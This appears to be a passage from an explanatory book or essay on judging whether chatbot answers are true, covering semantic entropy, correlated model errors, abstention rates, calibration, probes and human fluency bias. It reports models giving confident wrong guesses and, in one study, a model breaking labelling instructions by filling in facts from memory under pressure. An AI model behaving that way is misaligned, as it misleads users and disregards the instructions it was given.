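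### Asking the same model again

A model's repeated answers all come from the same source, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Suppose a reader asks repeatedly for someone's birthday. If the software always picks the most probable word, the model will usually give the same date every time, and the reader learns no more from a hundred answers than from one. If the software picks words at random according to their probabilities, repeated answers show how widely the model's probability is spread across dates, and a wide spread suggests that it has not learned the birthday.

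#### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a test. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and the word "semantic" means that the test compares the meanings of answers instead of their exact words. It has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, typically ten.
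2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do when the question is about the capital of France. Another language model or a specialised program makes this judgment.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each group. In the simplest version, p is the group's share of the answers.

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If seven give one date and three give another, it is 0.61. If all ten give different dates, it is 2.30, the highest possible value for ten answers.

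Llama 2 Chat 70B, for example, consistently and correctly named Portugal as the country whose national music is fado. Asked what the protein STARD10 does, it gave a different function each time, and the high entropy correctly marked its answer as unreliable. The grouping step can go wrong. When some answers gave 1998 as the launch of a television service and others gave 1 October 1998, the test treated them as disagreeing.

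Farquhar and colleagues measured how well the test separated right answers from wrong ones across 30 combinations of models and question sets. Given one right and one wrong answer, it would assign higher entropy to the wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Entropy calculated without grouping the answers by meaning would do so 69% of the time.

The test finds answers that vary, so it can miss false answers that stay the same. Sebastian Farquhar said in a statement from the University of Oxford (2024) that the method will not catch a model's consistent mistakes. For example, a model that has learned a common myth will repeat it. A model may also give the same default answer to questions it cannot answer, like the models that usually answered "ambidextrous" when asked about a stranger's handedness.

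Suppose two models each know 30% of birthdays and answer "1 January" for the rest. If both answer "1 January", the chance that they are right is only about 0.6%. If they agree on any other date, they are certain to be right. Agreement can therefore be much weaker evidence when the answer is one the models give by default.

#### How often repeated answers are right

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) examined 265,000 answers that 53 people had collected for a graduate computer science course. Each person asked OpenAI models the same question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

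The majority answer was more likely to be right when more of the 50 answers agreed, but the correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59. The correlation was stronger on AIME than on GPQA for every model. One likely reason is that AIME questions have many more possible wrong answers, so guesses are less likely to agree.

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model on the science questions. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of its answers agreed, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate. When it wrote out its reasoning first, the error rate in its high-agreement cases was 28%. Ding also found that some of the agreement on GPQA came from the position of the options. A model that tends to pick a certain letter will give consistent answers even when it doesn't know the right one.

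These models are no longer the newest, and the questions tested reasoning more than memory of rare facts. Still, the results show that a reader can't tell from the degree of agreement alone how likely an answer is to be right, and needs a record of how often that particular model is right when it agrees with itself.

#### Asking about neighbouring facts

A newer kind of test asks the model about related facts instead of repeating the question. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) began with 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading material to the prompt, such as other agents giving a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%. In one example, the model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but named Jacob Palis instead when the other agents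 did.

To predict which answers would survive, the researchers collected about eight neighbouring facts for each question, such as other facts about the person in the answer. They asked about each neighbour ten times and calculated the score

score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

where p is how often the model answers the original question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are how often it answers each of the m neighbouring questions correctly. If p is 1 and three neighbours have rates of 1, 0.9 and 0.4, the score is 0.71.

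The score did help identify fragile answers. When other agents interfered, the Qwen3 model's accuracy fell by 17.6% on roughly the third of questions with the highest scores, and by 28.8% on a group of the same size with the lowest scores. Xu and colleagues found a similar gap in the other three models they tested.

This experiment measured whether a model keeps a correct answer under pressure, not whether an unknown answer is correct. Calculating the score also requires knowing the right answer to every question, including the original one. But a reader can use the same idea by asking the model for related facts that are easy to check, such as where the botanist worked or what she published. Like the garden in Swansea, correct answers would be evidence that the model has learned about her, though they would not show that it has learned her birthday.

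### Asking a different model

A second model seems closer to a second witness, and disagreement between models is a useful warning. When the three chatbots expanded PGGB in three different ways, the reader had good reason to look elsewhere. Agreement is harder to interpret. The calculation that raised 30% to 98.5% assumed that two mistaken sources would almost never give the same wrong date, but models often learn from the same websites and may make the same mistakes.

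The next table changes only that assumption. Each source is still right 30% of the time, but whether one is right does not affect whether the other is.

| When both are wrong, how often they give the same date | Chance that an agreed date is right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 364 (errors independent and evenly spread) | 98.5% |
| 1% | 94.8% |
| 10% | 64.7% |
| 60% | 23.4% |

In the last row, an answer that both sources give is less credible than an answer from one of them alone, because the two share so many mistakes that most of the answers they agree on are wrong.

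#### How much models share their errors

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong option in multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. These rates do not apply directly to birthdays, which have far more possible wrong answers, but they show that different models' errors are not independent.

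Models made more similar errors when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and designs differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Adding more models does not solve the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The average correlation ρ between two models' errors was 0.39. The number of independent votes that k equally correlated models are worth is

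k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

which gives about 2.2 for the nine models. With this correlation, the formula never rises above 2.6, however many models join the panel.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of benchmark questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority was still usually right, so its agreement was evidence, but a reader would have done better to follow the best model.

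Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models both accept a false claim:

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the models accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, the share accepted by both is 0.5%. With a correlation of 0.25, about the average the researchers found for models' written answers, that share is 2.1%, more than four times as high.

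Gorbett and colleagues then compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families, using judgments read from the models' internal activity. With one method, the correlation fell from 0.36 within a family to 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the correlation also fell, but this share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A model from another family may make less similar errors but more of them, so each model's error rate matters as well as how different the models are.

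Models can agree even when there is nothing to know. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), language models wrote questions about things they had invented and marked one answer to each as correct. Thirteen models from four families then chose the marked answer 54% of the time on average. They chose it more often when the question was longer, so extra detail made agreement more likely.

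## Can a model's confidence or refusals separate knowledge from guesses?

Agreement from other models is weak evidence if they share the first model's mistakes, so a reader may look for signs of uncertainty in the first model instead. An answer's plausibility doesn't show whether the model had any information about the subject. But when it has none, the model might decline to answer, give its answer a low probability, or include a statement of uncertainty. Each sign is useful only if it accompanies guesses more often than grounded answers.

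### What an answer shows when a model can decline

Suppose a reader asks 1,000 questions about obscure botanists, and the model is grounded on 100 of them. As in the earlier examples, it is right 95% of the time when grounded and 2% of the time when it guesses. If it answers every question, 95 grounded answers and 18 guesses are right, or about 11% of the total.

Now suppose the model declines 80% of the 900 questions it would have to guess on. It still gives its 100 grounded answers, but only 180 guesses, of which about 4 are right. About 99 of its 280 answers, or 35%, are now true. Fewer of its answers are guesses, but the model has learned nothing new and its answers fit no better than before.

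The fact that the model answered is now evidence that it is grounded. If a model answers a share u of the questions on which it is grounded and a share v of the others, an answer has a likelihood ratio of u/v in favour of grounding. Here the ratio is 1/0.2, or 5. A fitting reply from a colleague who usually admits to not knowing has about the same ratio.

Refusals make a model's remaining answers more accurate only if they are selective. A model that declined 80% of all questions at random would have a ratio of 1, and its answers would still be right 11% of the time. If it instead declined 80% of the questions on which it would have to guess and half of those on which it was grounded, its answers would be right 22% of the time.

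The next table assumes that the model answers every question on which it is grounded.

| Guesses withheld | Answers given to 1,000 questions | Chance that an answer is true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 11% |
| 80% | 280 | 35% |
| 90% | 190 | 51% |
| 99% | 109 | 87% |

If a model has relevant knowledge for only a tenth of the questions, it has to withhold about nine in ten of its guesses for its answers to be more likely true than false.

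### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures something close to the share of guesses that a model fails to withhold. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, asks factual questions in fields such as business, law, health and software engineering. It defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

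The rate excludes questions the model answered correctly. It is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are false.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. A few weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

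The test also gives accuracy and a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. We can use these to work out how often a model is right when it answers, leaving aside partly correct answers. The last two columns of the table and the hallucination rate for Claude Fable 5.2 are calculated from rounded scores.

| Model | Correct, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Correct, of answers given |
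|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max effort) | 79% | about 57% | 12% | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58% | 11% | 4% | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 48% | 4% | 2% | 96% |

Claude Fable 5.2 answers far more of these questions correctly than Gemini 4 Argon, and most of its answers are right. But when it can't give the correct answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time, while Argon nearly always declines to answer. This difference matters far more for obscure subjects than for well-documented ones.

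If these rates carried over to the 900 botanist questions on which the model has to guess, a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's guessing rate of 59% would be right in about 17% of the answers it gave, and one with Gemini 4 Argon's rate of 4% would be right in about 70%. Nobody has shown that the rates do carry over, and the test's questions come from fields of economic importance and probably concern better-documented subjects.

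A low rate does not require much knowledge. Artificial Analysis lists the small model LFM3-1.7B at 8%, the third-lowest rate, and a program that always answered "I don't know" would score 0%. The rate also depends on settings. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

The rate also depends on the questions. Version 1.1, introduced in October 2026, removed questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Argon's rate on the older set was 15% (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026), so figures from the two versions are not comparable. Within the older version, the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Willingness to answer can therefore be much stronger evidence from one model than from another by the same company.

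### Stating the penalty for an error

A model's willingness to answer also depends on its instructions. Kalai and colleagues tested whether leading models could correctly adjust their willingness to answer when the question stated how errors would be scored. They call such questions "open rubric" because the test-taker can see the scoring rule.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p)L points on average. That is more than abstaining earns only if

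p > L / (1 + L)

A penalty of 1 point sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. The researchers instead stated the rule as partial credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentives. For example, if a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0.75 and an error earns nothing, the model should answer only above 75% confidence.

In February 2026, they added these rules to the SimpleQA questions and tested four models. With one exception, the models abstained more often each time the threshold rose. The table compares average scores under a 1-point penalty when the question mentioned the penalty and when it didn't.

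| Model | Penalty not mentioned | Penalty mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

All four models scored better when they had the rule, so they could withhold some of their worse answers on request. Claude's results without a rule suggest that its refusals were also selective. It declined about a third of the questions and got 55% of the rest right. When told never to abstain, it answered 46% of all questions correctly, up from 37%. If it then answered every question it had previously declined, only about 27% of those extra answers were right.

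The models abstained far too rarely when errors were heavily penalized. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, worse than if they had always abstained. The score is the share of right answers minus L times the share of wrong ones, where L is the penalty, so it is negative exactly when the proportion of given answers that are right falls below L/(1 + L). With the 9-point penalty, the instructions made it worthwhile to answer only above 90% certainty, but fewer than 90% of the answers given were right. With the 3-point penalty, the threshold was 75%, and fewer than 75% were right.

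A reader can use the method by asking a model to answer only if it is at least 90% sure. On this evidence, that should remove some guesses, but it does not justify 90% confidence in the remaining answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state such a threshold. Their scoring also has categories only for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so it gives no credit for a hedge such as "I would guess".

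Vaguer demands for accuracy can have the opposite effect. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, had three models label the occupation, age and country of people in short texts, using only what the texts stated. When a text gave none of this information, the right label was "cannot determine". When warned that annotators with low accuracy would lose their place on the project, GPT-5.6 Luna supplied a famous person's occupation from memory in about 26% of such texts, up from 17% without the warning. The warning did not include any statement that abstaining could count as accurate, whereas Kalai and colleagues' rule gave abstention an explicit value.

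### The probability of the answer

A refusal is an all-or-nothing signal, but the model's probabilities could provide a finer one. Someone who could see a pretrained model's probabilities could easily tell a birthday it has learned from one it is guessing, even though the sentences look alike.

Early evidence was encouraging. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when these were suitably formatted. For open questions, the model proposed an answer and then judged it, and the probability it gave to "True" served as its confidence. They also trained models to predict, before trying a question, whether they could answer it. The models did this fairly well, and the ability partly carried over to new kinds of question, though their predictions were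 less well calibrated there.

Post-training can make this signal less reliable. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) compared the model's performance on part of the MMLU exam before and after post-training. The pretrained model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, and post-training made the match much worse. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for producing the best-rated answer, which does little to keep its probabilities in line with how often each answer is true.

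Kalai and colleagues argue that a model should be poorly calibrated after post-training, but they mean that its probabilities should no longer match the text it learned to imitate. A model could lose this kind of calibration by declining to guess and still give sensible probabilities that its answers are correct.

Even a well-calibrated model's confidence may not separate knowledge from guesses. The model in the botanist example is right 11% of the time if it always answers. If it gave every answer a confidence of 11%, it would be almost perfectly calibrated, but a reader could not tell the 95 correct grounded answers from the rest. To be useful, confidence has to be higher for true answers than for false ones.

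An answer's probability also depends on its wording, which is a practical difficulty. It is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so it tends to be lower for longer answers. Different wordings of the same claim, such as "Paris" and "the city of Paris", each get only part of the claim's probability. A common correction for length takes the nth root of the product for an answer with n tokens. Semantic entropy instead groups repeated answers by meaning. Most people who use a chatbot also never see a probability.

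### Confidence in words

Readers can see the model's own description of how sure it is, and they can ask for a percentage. On Humanity's Last Exam, models give a confidence with each answer. Kalai and colleagues report that most models had calibration errors above 70% in mid-2025, when none had answered 30% of the questions correctly. A model that gave 90% confidence for every answer and was right 15% of the time would have an error of 75%. The test probably makes models look worse than they are in ordinary use, because its makers chose questions that leading models had failed.

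Kalai and colleagues also explain why this error does not measure hallucination. A model that always stated 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated if all its answers were wrong, and would have the largest possible error if they were all right. A stated percentage can therefore warn readers, but it does not remove the false answer, and some readers will ignore the warning.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of getting a model to judge a proposed answer. In early tests, asking for a score in words worked substantially worse than measuring the probability the model gave to "True". This suggests that a stated score leaves out some of the model's information about an answer's reliability. Similarly, Gemma 2 leaned towards "yes" when asked whether it was sure of names that its own components marked as unfamiliar. But the evidence comes from small models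 and concerns answers that the researchers presented for checking, so it does not show how much to trust a current chatbot that volunteers "I'm fairly certain".

### Probes of the model's internal activity

Researchers can bypass the model's words by training a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict, for example, whether an answer is correct. Most readers can't use probes, but companies could build them into their products.

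#### Ranking true answers above false ones

Gekhman and colleagues asked whether a model's internal activity contains information that its output probabilities don't. They used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, chosen because the answers are hard to guess. Three small open models, from Meta, Google and Mistral, each produced about 1,000 answers to every question. Another language model marked the answers correct or incorrect, and the researchers added the true answer if it was missing.

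They then scored every answer in several ways and calculated

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer

For example, if a question has 2 correct wordings and 10 wrong answers, there are 20 pairs. A method that ranks 15 of them correctly has a K of 0.75.

In all three models, the probe ranked answers better than any method based on output probabilities. Its relative advantage averaged 40%, which would raise a K of 0.50 to 0.70, and ranged from 14% for Meta's Llama to 57% for Google's Gemma.

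On 9% of the questions, the probe scored the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. A model that gives a false answer may therefore still have learned something about the fact, which agrees with the later finding that large models fail to recall many facts they have stored. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score was correct 12% more often, in relative terms, than taking the models' usual answers.

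K compares answers to the same question, and one of them ranks first even if all 1,000 candidates are false. A probe could therefore rank answers well without giving a reader who has only one answer a reliable cut-off for deciding whether it is probably true.

#### Telling real subjects from invented ones

Another kind of probe looks at the subject before the model answers. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) tested Pythia, a family of open models from 2023 whose training text is public. The researchers took real people, companies and products from Wikipedia and invented counterparts of the same kind, such as an Australian-sounding name in place of the Australian cyclist Allan Peiper. In samples checked against the training text, the real names typically appeared hundreds of times and the invented ones at most twice.

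The probe read the model's activity at the end of the name. For the models with more than 2 billion parameters, it ranked a real name above an invented one more than 90% of the time. It worked best on activity from just before the middle layers of the network.

People who are unsure of a detail often give a vaguer answer that is still true. Someone who doesn't know that Peiper was born in Victoria may say "in Australia". Srinivas and colleagues call this a "Gricean retreat", after the philosopher Paul Grice, who described how speakers are expected to be informative but to assert only what they have reason to believe. If models did this, a specific answer would be a sign of knowledge.

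The Pythia models almost always gave specific places, for real and invented people alike. One possible explanation was that a model's first word constrains the rest of its answer. To test this, the researchers compared the probabilities of complete endings, some specific but wrong and others vague but right, such as "his hometown". The smallest models assigned higher probability to the vague endings, perhaps because they consist of common words, but the larger models assigned higher probability to the specific, false ones. Longer descriptions of the person strengthened this tendency.

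A second probe could predict, shortly before the answer, whether it would be specific or vague. The models therefore contained signals of both unfamiliarity and the coming answer's precision, but did not use unfamiliarity to control precision. In Pythia, the precision of an answer did not indicate whether it was grounded. Current chatbots may do better, because post-training for chat, which Pythia lacks, can connect unfamiliarity to refusal.

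### Names that models wrongly recognise

A model can also be wrong about whether it recognises a name. Wang and Song gave three commercial models the names of 995 of the people with the most-viewed English Wikipedia pages, along with invented names matched to them by region and gender. They asked each model whether it recognised a specific real person by that name, and told it not to guess. The last row of the table is the first row divided by the second.

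| | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous people recognised | 92.7% | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Invented names "recognised" | 5.1% | 19.9% | 14.5% |
| Likelihood ratio of a claim to recognise | 18 | 5 | 7 |

A model's claim to recognise a name is therefore evidence, but its strength varies widely between models. If a model has learned about one in ten of the people whose names a reader enters, such a claim raises the chance that it has learned about the person from 10% to 67% for Claude, 43% for GPT and 36% for Gemini. These figures are probably too high for obscure people, because a model will recognise fewer of them than of celebrities.

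But some of the recognitions counted as false may have been correct. Wang and Song removed invented names that belonged to notable people, judging notability by the number of linked pages in Wikidata. A less prominent person could still share one of the remaining names, and the model may have read about that person.

Given a famous name with one letter changed, the models also pointed to the original person in 66% to 95% of cases. This helps someone who mistyped the name, but someone asking about an unknown person with a similar name could get the celebrity's biography instead.

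The labelling experiment shows how much more reliable answers can be when a model gives them selectively. One text about Sheryl Crow mentioned only that she liked walking and had a vegetable plot. GPT-5.6 Luna still labelled her occupation as entertainment, which is true of the singer but has no basis in the text. Across all the texts without relevant information, it gave 359 such labels for famous names, and 354 (98.6%) were true of the famous person. It never assigned the same facts to people with invented names.

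Those labels broke the instructions, but they were grounded in the model's training. The result covers only cases in which the model chose to answer, and the people involved are among the best documented in the world. When the model was asked whether it recognised invented names, its claims that it did were much less trustworthy.

### Subjects unlike anything in the training data

The invented people in these experiments had ordinary first names and surnames, and the invented companies and products were of familiar kinds. The results therefore show how well models detect a new member of a known category, but not what happens when the training data contained nothing similar, as with a question in a language the model has not learned.

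Guesses might be easier to detect when the subject is completely unfamiliar to the model. Models gave more false answers about PHANTOMBENCH's invented concepts when the concepts looked more realistic, which suggests that familiar parts can be misleading. A subject with no familiar parts would offer fewer false cues, and a model can decline a question without knowing anything about its subject.

But the methods for measuring confidence also depend on examples. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on about 2,000 questions of the same four types as the test questions. Kadavath's models were less well calibrated when predicting their success on new tasks. A probe trained on questions about record labels and spouses may respond differently to questions in a field where nobody has checked the model's answers.

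The arithmetic also becomes less favourable if the model is grounded on only 1% of the questions instead of 10%, with the same accuracy as before.

| Guesses withheld | Answers true if 10% of questions are grounded | Answers true if 1% are grounded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 3% |
| 80% | 35% | 6% |
| 90% | 51% | 11% |
| 99% | 87% | 49% |

The model that withholds 99% of its guesses does so in both columns, but in the second it has so few grounded answers that it gives about as many guesses as grounded answers. If no question is grounded, every answer it gives is a guess. Declining more often then reduces the number of false answers, but the remaining answers are still right only 2% of the time.

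## Why do readers take a fitting answer for a true one?

Most people who use a chatbot see only its answer, not its probabilities or a probe's score. When the answer suits the question, they feel that it is probably right. Tversky and Kahneman called this feeling the illusion of validity in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). People are confident in a prediction when it fits the information they have, and pay too little attention to how good that information is.

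In one of their examples, people read a personality description that matches the stereotype of a librarian and predict with great confidence that the person is a librarian, even if the description is short, unreliable or out of date. A worthless description can match the stereotype just as closely as an accurate one.

Knowing about the problem does not necessarily help. Tversky and Kahneman note that psychologists often feel sure of predictions based on job interviews, even though they know the research showing that such interviews predict poorly. Similarly, someone who understands how language models work may still be convinced when a model answers that something is a closed-end fund traded in New York.

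Confidence also rises when several pieces of information agree. People are more confident about a student's final grades after seeing a first-year record of straight Bs than after seeing a mixture of As and Cs. But pieces of information often agree because they partly repeat each other. Suppose two tests each have a correlation of 0.4 with later grades. If the tests are unrelated to each other, the best prediction from both has a correlation of 0.57 with the grades. If the tests have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, their scores will agree much more often, but the best prediction has a correlation of only 0.42, barely better than a single test. The birthday, birthplace and university in a chatbot's answer may agree for a similar reason, since the model generated each one to fit the text before it.

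### Ease of reading

How true a statement feels depends partly on how easy it is to read or understand, which psychologists call processing fluency. Schwarz (2023) explains that this ease makes people more likely to accept a statement as true and to find something beautiful, even when the ease has an irrelevant cause. This may be one reason lovely explanations seem likely.

*The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) reviews the evidence, including a 1999 experiment in which Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" and asked whether each was true. People were more likely to call a statement true when it contrasted strongly with the background than when it contrasted moderately. *Processing of veracity cues* adds that they called the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict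 and the easier ones more often, regardless of the facts. Print contrast is unrelated to where Osorno is, so its likelihood ratio is 1, but it still changed people's judgments.

People also found aphorisms such as "Birds of a feather flock together" more believable than versions that didn't rhyme, such as one ending in "flock conjointly". Repetition can make a statement more believable too, even when people have been warned that it is false. In a 1992 experiment, Begg and colleagues told people that everything one voice said was true and everything another voice said was false. Later, people were more likely to judge the "false" statements true than statements they had never heard. They had apparently forgotten which voice they heard, but the statements still felt familiar. In the same way, a reader who doubts a chatbot's answer today could come to believe it later.

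Ease seems to make a statement more convincing when it is unexpected. Reber and Unkelbach report that ease had an especially strong effect on how true people judged a statement to be when an easy statement followed a series of harder ones. Someone who asks about an obscure area of genomics may expect a difficult answer, so a clear one could be particularly persuasive. This is a guess, because the experiments tested single statements rather than chatbot answers.

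### When ease is a good sign of truth

Reber and Unkelbach defend the habit of trusting statements that are easy to process. Like process reliabilists, they ask whether the habit mostly produces true beliefs, but they set a low bar, counting it as reliable if it leads to the right judgment significantly more than half the time. They argue that it does if most of the statements a person has encountered are true. A statement encountered before is easier to process, so under this condition ease is a sign of truth.

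Suppose, for example, that a quiz contains 100 true and 100 false statements. A woman taking it has already seen 30 of the true ones and 10 of the false ones, so three-quarters of those are true. Eighty percent of the statements she has seen feel easy to read, compared with 40% of the others.

| | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| Met before and easy | 24 | 8 |
| New and easy | 28 | 36 |
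| All easy statements | 52 | 44 |
| All hard statements | 48 | 56 |

If she calls every easy statement true and every hard one false, she will be right about 52 true statements and 56 false ones, or 54% of the quiz. That is better than chance, but the likelihood ratio for ease is only 52/44, or about 1.2. If she had instead met 10 of the true statements and 30 of the false ones, she would get 46% of the quiz right by the same method.

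Ease of reading helps a reader judge truth slightly, but only for statements she has seen before. A reader who asks a chatbot for an obscure botanist's birthday has seen neither the true date nor any false one. "She was born on 10 September in Cardiff" is easy to read because the reader has seen thousands of sentences like it, and "11 September" would be just as easy. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, which means that the ease of reading is no evidence that the date is true.

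Familiar structure makes a statement easier to process, and Reber and Unkelbach point out that a new statement can resemble true ones without being true. They add that people seem unable to tell why a statement was easy to process. A reader can therefore mistake familiarity with a sentence's form for familiarity with the fact it states, and language models are very good at producing familiar forms.

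Taken literally, their condition may still hold for chatbots. If 90% of a chatbot's answers are true, someone who believes every fluent answer will be right 90% of the time. But someone who ignored the style and believed every answer would do equally well. Their success comes from the share of answers that are true, and it disappears when that share drops. In the earlier example of questions about obscure botanists, where 11% of the answers were true, someone who believed every fluent answer would be wrong 89% of the time.

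Under the right conditions, people can learn to reverse their habit of trusting fluent answers. In a 2007 experiment by Unkelbach, some participants first saw statements in which the easy-to-read ones were all false and the hard-to-read ones all true. They were then more likely to believe unfamiliar statements that were hard to read. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* also supports the view that how people interpret cues like ease of reading depends on what they have learned from their surroundings.

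A chatbot's readers have much less to learn from than Unkelbach's participants did. Those participants knew which training statements were true, and ease of reading perfectly distinguished the true statements from the false ones. A chatbot's true and false answers are about equally easy to read. Its readers also seldom find out that an answer about an obscure subject was false, so they get little feedback that would teach them to be careful.

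### How people judge models' answers

In the classic experiments, people read single statements on a screen or heard them read aloud. More recent experiments use text written by language models, which can also explain and defend an answer.

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested whether arguments for or against an answer change how plausible it seems. They took 100 common-sense questions, half about social situations and half about general knowledge of everyday life, and used the correct answer and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against every answer. People then rated the answers from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The researchers compared these 3,000 ratings with 1,000 earlier ones made without the arguments.

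One question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The correct answer is "bedroom". GPT-4o generated an argument for this answer, that a bedroom is a private space, and one against it, that people in many households share a bedroom. Both arguments describe circumstances that would make the answer more or less likely, without adding any information about the person in the question.

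The table shows the average ratings. The first row is calculated from the changes that Palta and colleagues report.

| Argument shown | Social: correct | Social: wrong | General: correct | General: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

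An argument in favour of an answer made it seem more plausible if it was wrong, but less plausible if it was correct. The difference in plausibility between correct and wrong answers shrank from 1.77 points to 1.03 for the social questions and from 1.94 to 1.05 for the general ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that people grow suspicious when someone argues for the obvious. For example, people who read an argument that a bedroom is a plausible place to listen to the radio may start to doubt that it is the best answer.

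For the social questions, the overall change in ratings with supporting arguments narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.069), but the other changes passed it. Because participants rated plausibility, the study does not measure how many would have accepted a wrong answer as true. Still, the arguments moved their ratings even though nearly everyone has some expertise in common sense. Readers who know nothing about a subject are less able to resist such arguments.

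Asking another model to judge the argument may make things worse. When OpenAI models rated wrong answers, supporting arguments raised the ratings by 0.88 and 1.03 points, about twice as much as when people rated them.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the probabilities the model assigned to them. Participants read the model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with its explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They tended to overestimate the model's accuracy, and their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's probabilities did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

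Both gaps narrowed when the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's confidence. Tone can therefore be useful evidence if it varies with the model's chance of being right. The usual explanations conveyed too little of the model's uncertainty to the reader.

A polished style can even make up for errors. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* reports that users rated an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. The equal ratings do not show that users ignored accuracy, because the eloquent system's style made up for any loss in ratings from its errors.

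#### Conversation and friendliness

In a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong" (reported in McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Sundar thinks one reason is that the reply seems tailored to the person's question. If he is right, a fitting answer is persuasive partly because it looks like attention to the reader's needs.

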